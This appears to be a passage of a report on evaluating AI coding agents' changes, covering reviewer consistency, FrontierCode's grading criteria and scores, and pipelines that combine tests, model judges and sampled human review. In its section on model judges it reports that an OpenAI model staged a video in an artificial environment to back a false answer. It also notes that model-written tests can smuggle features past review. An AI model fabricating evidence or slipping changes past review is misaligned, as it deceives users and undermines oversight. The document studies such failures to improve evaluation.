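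To measure consistency, the reviewer can judge 15 of the changes again a few weeks later, without seeing the first verdicts. Suppose three of the new verdicts, or 20%, differ from the originals. If each verdict has the same chance *e* of being a slip, two verdicts on the same change will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 0.2 gives an *e* of about 11%, or roughly six slips in the 54 verdicts on the agents' changes. That is more than the four-task gap between X and Y, though slips in both directions partly cancel out. Slips probably don't fully explain the 75% baseline, because a reviewer who slipped 11% of the time would still accept about 89% of fixes that met their standards. The rest of the shortfall may come from a difference in standards, which the team could settle by discussing the five rejected fixes.

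If two people review the same changes, the owner should report their raw agreement as well as Cohen's kappa. Kappa can look poor when reviewers accept nearly everything, as *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes about its own raters. Two reviewers who agree on 85% of changes have a kappa of 0.70 if each accepts half of them, but only 0.53 if each accepts 80%, because they would then agree more often by chance.

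The full review covers 89 changes and takes about 15 hours at ten minutes each. A team that can't spare the time can pick 20 tasks at random and review both agents' passing changes on those. Reviewing only the changes that look doubtful also takes less time, but it gives only a minimum count of faulty changes. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security fixes, an expert saw a change only when two ratings of it differed by more than 20 points out of 100. The expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing fixes incomplete, but the true number could be higher because the expert didn't see fixes that both ratings got wrong in the same way.

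## FrontierCode and whether a person must judge

Reviewing changes by hand takes hours, and a team has to do it again for every new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to avoid this repetition by having maintainers write down their standards once, in a form that software can apply to any change. Its benchmark, FrontierCode, catches many faults that ordinary tests miss. It is less clear whether maintainers would reach the same verdicts if they read the changes themselves.

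### How FrontierCode turns standards into a score

Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers built tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. They started from chains of related pull requests or from requests they wrote themselves, rather than collecting single pull requests automatically. The briefs are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's testing and style guidelines, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

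Six kinds of check grade each change. The examples apply them to the billing code from earlier.

| Check | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The grader runs the maintainer's tests | Instalments add up to the total |
| Adapted tests | A model first edits the tests to fit the agent's names and wording | The test calls the agent's function instead of `allocate_cents` |
| Commands | The grader runs the project's build and style checks | The formatter finds nothing to change |
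| Reversed tests | The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail | The agent's test detects the lost cent |
| Scope | Rules limit which files and how many lines may change | The tax report stays as it was |
| Written criteria | A model judge scores the change against a sentence or two | The change reuses the existing rounding function |

Adapted tests deal with the unfair naming requirements that OpenAI found in public benchmarks. But a model that loosens a test too much while adapting it will let a wrong change pass.

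The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a criterion that a change must meet to be merged, and failing one sets the score to zero. A change that meets every blocker scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, if reusing the rounding function is a non-blocker worth 20% of the weight, a change that fails only that criterion scores 80%. A change that loses a cent scores zero even if it is elegant, because it fails a blocker.

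Blockers make the score sensitive to small grading errors. Suppose a task has ten blockers, and each wrongly rejects a good change 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a good change scores zero is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 14 blockers it is about 25%.

In one FrontierCode task, the criteria catch a fault that no test of the output could. The agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to a C++ project and use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the standard error stream. The output is identical, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, each multi-line warning will be split between two places. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the attempt scores zero, though another maintainer might have asked for the same correction in a comment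 and merged the change ten minutes later.

### The 81% figure

Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or unfinished solution, to find weak criteria. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to find criteria that are too strict. The author also writes four more solutions meant to get different scores between 0 and 100%. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. A researcher at Cognition reviews every task, and researchers solve a random selection of tasks themselves.

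Cognition says that all this gives FrontierCode an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere in the same announcement, the 81% refers to all misclassifications, which would include correct changes that the grader rejects. Datacurve's check of SWE-Bench Pro put false passes at 8.5% of attempts and false fails at 24%. If those figures applied here, an 81% reduction would leave false passes in 1.6% of attempts under the first reading, or errors of either kind in 6.2% under the second.

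Neither figure would measure agreement with maintainers. Cognition analysed agents' attempts to find grading errors, but its announcement reports no test in which maintainers judged fresh changes without seeing the grader's verdict. The maintainers wrote the criteria, which presumably reflect what they think they want, but people often discover further objections when they see an actual change.

### Results, and Cognition's own models

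In June, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) listed the same model at 46.5% on the 100-task set of version 1.1. The 12-point rise must come mostly from changes to the benchmark or its set-up, so scores from different versions can't be compared directly. Version 1.1 also gives a zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which is a necessary precaution when the projects are public.

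Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, describes a harder set from 55% more repositories. The reference solutions touch 67% more files, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. These are the scores of eight models, each at its best effort setting.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
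| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The score combines zeros for blocked changes with partial marks for the rest, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. The new version does separate the models better, widening the gap between first and last from 11 points to 28.

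Many of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For instance, if the brief describes a bug in one function, the agent should notice the same bug in a similar function and fix both, as a good developer would. But OpenAI's auditors treated tests for unmentioned problems as a fault. The difference is whether a competent reader could have inferred the unstated requirement from the brief and the code, and two reviewers could easily disagree about that.

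SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, which it sells through Devin. All ten people named on FrontierCode's announcement are also credited on SWE-1.7, the model before SWE-2, so the people who decided what the benchmark should reward were also training a model to do well at such work. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. A table further down shows that SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

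On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, presumably because it inherited a weakness from Kimi K3, the open model from which Cognition trained it. Kimi K3 also did badly on the new tasks. SWE-2 led it by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of the extra training carried over, which suggests that Cognition hadn't tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks. Cognition also published the unflattering result, as Cursor did with Composer, but it keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check the criteria.

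### Working and tasteful solutions

FrontierCode's blockers include both wrong behaviour and poor design, so a zero doesn't reveal which was the problem. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) keeps the two apart. A solution works if it passes fixed tests and also the tests of a "validation agent", which writes tests to suit each submission. To count as "tasteful", a working solution must also meet four conditions:

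- a score above 0.5 on a list of quality criteria
- less than twice the permitted measure of bloat
- more than 2 out of 5 for following the codebase's practices
- more than 2 out of 5 for relative taste

These thresholds are modest, yet in the July 2026 results the best model, Opus 4.8, produced tasteful solutions to only 24.0% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 19.4% and GPT-5.5 reached 16.0%.

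The rate of working solutions matters for interpreting such numbers. An agent could reach 24% by producing working solutions for 30% of the tasks, most of them well written, or for 60% of the tasks, most of them badly written. A team with the first agent needs a more capable model, while a team with the second might improve its results substantially with better instructions or a round of review comments. The owner of a private benchmark can record both the share of solutions that work and the share that are also well written with little extra work, since the reviewer only needs to look at changes that work.

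### Tests miss much of what reviewers object to

People who say that only a person can finally judge a change may mean that tests miss what matters, that no automatic grader yet matches a competent reviewer, or that somebody must answer for accepting the change. Strong evidence supports the first claim. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the March study described earlier, maintainers accepted only about 40% of the changes that had passed the tests. FrontierCode's logging task shows how a change can behave perfectly and still cause trouble later.

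Such trouble may not appear until someone builds on the change, and most benchmarks don't test this because they restore clean code before each task. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 168 sequences, each with 3 to 11 pull requests, from six Python projects. For 15 of these sequences, they had agents make each change first on the developers' clean code, and then on top of the agents' own earlier changes.

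| Model | Solved on clean code, of 80 | Solved in sequence, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 45 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 35 | 26 |

Shastry and colleagues attribute the drop to the "spillover" of earlier buggy or inefficient code, but their own analysis of the failures suggests an at least partly different cause. In the sequences, the agent kept one long conversation as well as its code, and in 20 of Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures it went back to an earlier request instead of doing the current one. If it had solved those 20, it would have reached 55, slightly more than on clean code. Confusion about the task could therefore explain the whole drop for this model.

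The researchers also measured the code with SonarQube, a program that estimates how hard code is to follow and how long the problems it flags would take to fix, known as technical debt. The agents generally added more complexity and technical debt than the developers had. In one project, Gemini 3 Pro solved all seven pull requests, but its estimated debt rose abruptly near the end, while the developers' debt stayed close to zero. In another, the developers' changes often reduced complexity, perhaps because they tidied the code as they worked.

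This is reasonable evidence that passing changes can leave code in worse condition, but it comes from a few sequences and from a program's estimates. Nobody measured how much longer later work took. Gabe Orlanski compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on programs that grow through successive requests, and he describes one way later work could become increasingly slow. The function that receives every command is the easiest place to add something, so agents keep adding to it until it contains much of the program.

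A team can test for this on its own repository by choosing four or five past changes to the same module and having an agent make them in order without restoring the code in between. Starting a new conversation for each change would keep confusion about the task from distorting the result.

All of this is a reason to check more than the code's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that a person has to do the judging. Scope rules, static analysis and model judges can all do some of that checking.

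### Whether a grader can match a competent reviewer

To find out whether a person must judge, one would give the same unlabelled changes to a model grader and two competent reviewers. Because reviewers sometimes disagree, the grader should only have to agree with each reviewer as often as the reviewers agree with each other. FrontierCode's announcement contains no such comparison, and METR compared its maintainers with tests rather than model judges, so neither answers the question.

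Automatic review already does better than people in some cases. While auditing tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, an agent found a security hole in code that a project had merged. People confirmed it, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Human approval had not made the projects' original changes a reliable standard, and the reference solution now differs from the original change in 80% of the tasks, partly because such audits kept finding overlooked cases.

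On the other hand, a model judge may favour related models, and it can be misled by an agent's report. Luu asked an OpenAI model to find the change that had introduced a bug. The model named one and supplied a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce this by hand, he found that the model had staged the video in an artificial environment. A judge that relied only on the agent's report and video would probably have accepted the answer. A judge should run the code itself, in an environment the agent couldn't alter.

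Grading a benchmark is also very different from reviewing new work. FrontierCode's maintainers knew each task and its solution, and spent a working week writing down what to look for. A new pull request has no such list. Even if FrontierCode's grader agreed perfectly with maintainers on the benchmark's tasks, that wouldn't show that a model could review changes without criteria written in advance.

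A less time-consuming version of the method is promising for a private benchmark. Forty tasks at 40 hours each would take 1,600 hours, which few teams could justify. But a team that has already reviewed a batch of agents' changes can turn its most common objections into a dozen criteria for the whole repository, and add one or two blockers per task. It can then check the resulting grader against its own verdicts on reviewed changes that it didn't use to write the criteria.

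### A decision that someone answers for

Even if a grader could predict a maintainer's verdict every time, the maintainer might still have to make the decision. If the billing change overcharges customers, somebody has to explain it to them, repair the accounts and decide whether to keep using the agent. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, argues that AI-written code reaches production only when a person with taste and accountability is willing to take responsibility for it. A study of error rates can't confirm or refute this claim because it is about responsibility.

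Some decisions also have no correct answer until someone makes them. The accountants' preferences and the company's promises to customers may determine whether the leftover cent goes on the first instalment or the last, and supporting payment plans at all is a business decision. A grader can apply the company's choice once it exists, but has no correct answer to check against before then. A maintainer who changes the project's direction may also rightly reject code that last month's criteria would have approved.

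A person doesn't have to read every line to be responsible for the code. A manager can answer for a process without inspecting each result, as companies already do when they let software install routine updates overnight. Responsibility seems to require that a named person chose the rules, can find out how well they work, and can stop or reverse a change. Requiring a person to approve every change can weaken responsibility. Someone who had to approve 200 changes a day would need 33 hours to read them at ten minutes each, so most of the approvals would mean nothing.

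### Luu's case for testing in place of review

Luu, who spent about a decade at the small processor design company Centaur, goes further and argues that heavy testing can replace most review. Centaur's engineers didn't review each other's work by default, but could ask for a second opinion on something tricky. They wrote almost no tests by hand. When Luu left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were testing the work of some 20 designers and 20 test engineers around the clock. Roughly 80% of the machines generated and ran new random tests. The rest reran tests that had once found a bug, and running all of those took three months. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

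Luu estimates that typical software companies, which rely on review, ship bugs at perhaps a thousand times that rate per person. If so, a company can't defend review just by saying its users couldn't tolerate more bugs.

The billing example shows why random tests are so effective. A tester writes a program that picks totals at random and checks that the instalments add up to the total and differ by at most one cent. Agent 1's code, which gave all the leftover cents to the first instalment, fails whenever two cents are left over. With three instalments, that happens for a third of all totals. A developer writing tests by hand has to think of such a total, for example 10,001, whereas the chance that 20 random totals all miss the fault is (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300.

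This kind of test needs a rule that holds for every input. Processor designers can get such rules from the manual, which states what each instruction must do, but few companies have a manual for their reminder emails or settings page. Luu has often heard this objection and rejects it, having since tried the method successfully on every kind of software that anyone offered as an exception. Others who took up the method also found bugs quickly, including some in web browsers and the HTML specification.

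That is good evidence that ordinary software would benefit from random testing, but weaker evidence that ordinary companies could then drop review. Finding bugs that reviewers missed doesn't show that the tests would catch what reviewers find. The account of Centaur also comes from one former employee. Luu thinks the biggest difference from a typical software company was probably the dedicated test engineers, one for every designer, and estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort. Centaur's engineers still used plenty of human judgement, but they used it to design tests instead of to read changes.

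Models can't yet take over that job. Luu finds the tests they write poor and quotes compiler engineer Em Chu, who describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". A random test generator written by a model often finds serious bugs within minutes but leaves out basic kinds of input, unless a person who knows what to vary directs the model. Luu hasn't managed to build a loop of agents that improves software quality without outside feedback, such as occasional human input or a gradual release with close monitoring. At Luu's current employer, people still review the fixes that agents write for support tickets.

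Random tests also check only behaviour. Luu warns that when agents ship hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything not constrained from degrading will degrade rapidly. A billing module with the same 40 lines copied into six places can pass every random test. Perhaps the duplication matters less if agents also do the maintenance, but the next agent to change those lines still has to find all six copies.

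### Tests, a model judge and a person

The two sides are compatible if tests, model judges and people each do the checks they are good at. In this invented example, agents write 1,000 changes, of which a careful reviewer would accept 400. Tests reject the plainly broken ones, and a model judge reads the 530 that pass. The judge approves those it is confident about and refers the rest to a person.

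| | Good changes | Bad changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents submit | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Tests reject | 20 | 450 | 470 |
| Judge clears | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Judge refers to a person | 95 | 135 | 230 |

The person reads all 230 referred changes and a random 60 of the 300 that the judge cleared. At ten minutes each, the 290 reviews take about 48 hours, compared with 88 hours to review everything that passed the tests.

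The random sample is essential because a reviewer can't find the judge's confident mistakes by reading only the referred changes. In this example, the reviewer would expect to find three bad changes among the 60, or 5%. The Wilson method then gives a range of 2% to 14% for the true rate, so the 300 cleared changes might contain anywhere from 5 to 41 bad ones. To be confident that the rate is below 2%, a team would have to read about 150 cleared changes and find nothing wrong with any of them.

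For a benchmark, the sample also corrects the score. The reviewer accepts 95 of the referred changes and 95% of the sample, so the estimated number of good changes is 95 + 0.95 × 300 = 380, plus or minus about 15. A full review of the 530 would have found almost the same number. The remaining 20 good changes are among those the tests rejected, and reading a few dozen of the rejected changes would give a rough idea of how strict the tests are. When the benchmark compares several agents, each needs its own sample, because the judge might be more lenient with one of them.

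In daily work, the person responsible for the code should set the rules before seeing the results. Changes to payments or passwords might always go to a reviewer, whatever the judge's verdict. If more than, say, 5% of a month's sample of cleared changes turns out to be bad, the reviewer reads all the cleared changes, and the judge can't clear any more until someone has found the cause. A team with only 40 benchmark tasks and two agents can leave out the judge and read everything that passes.
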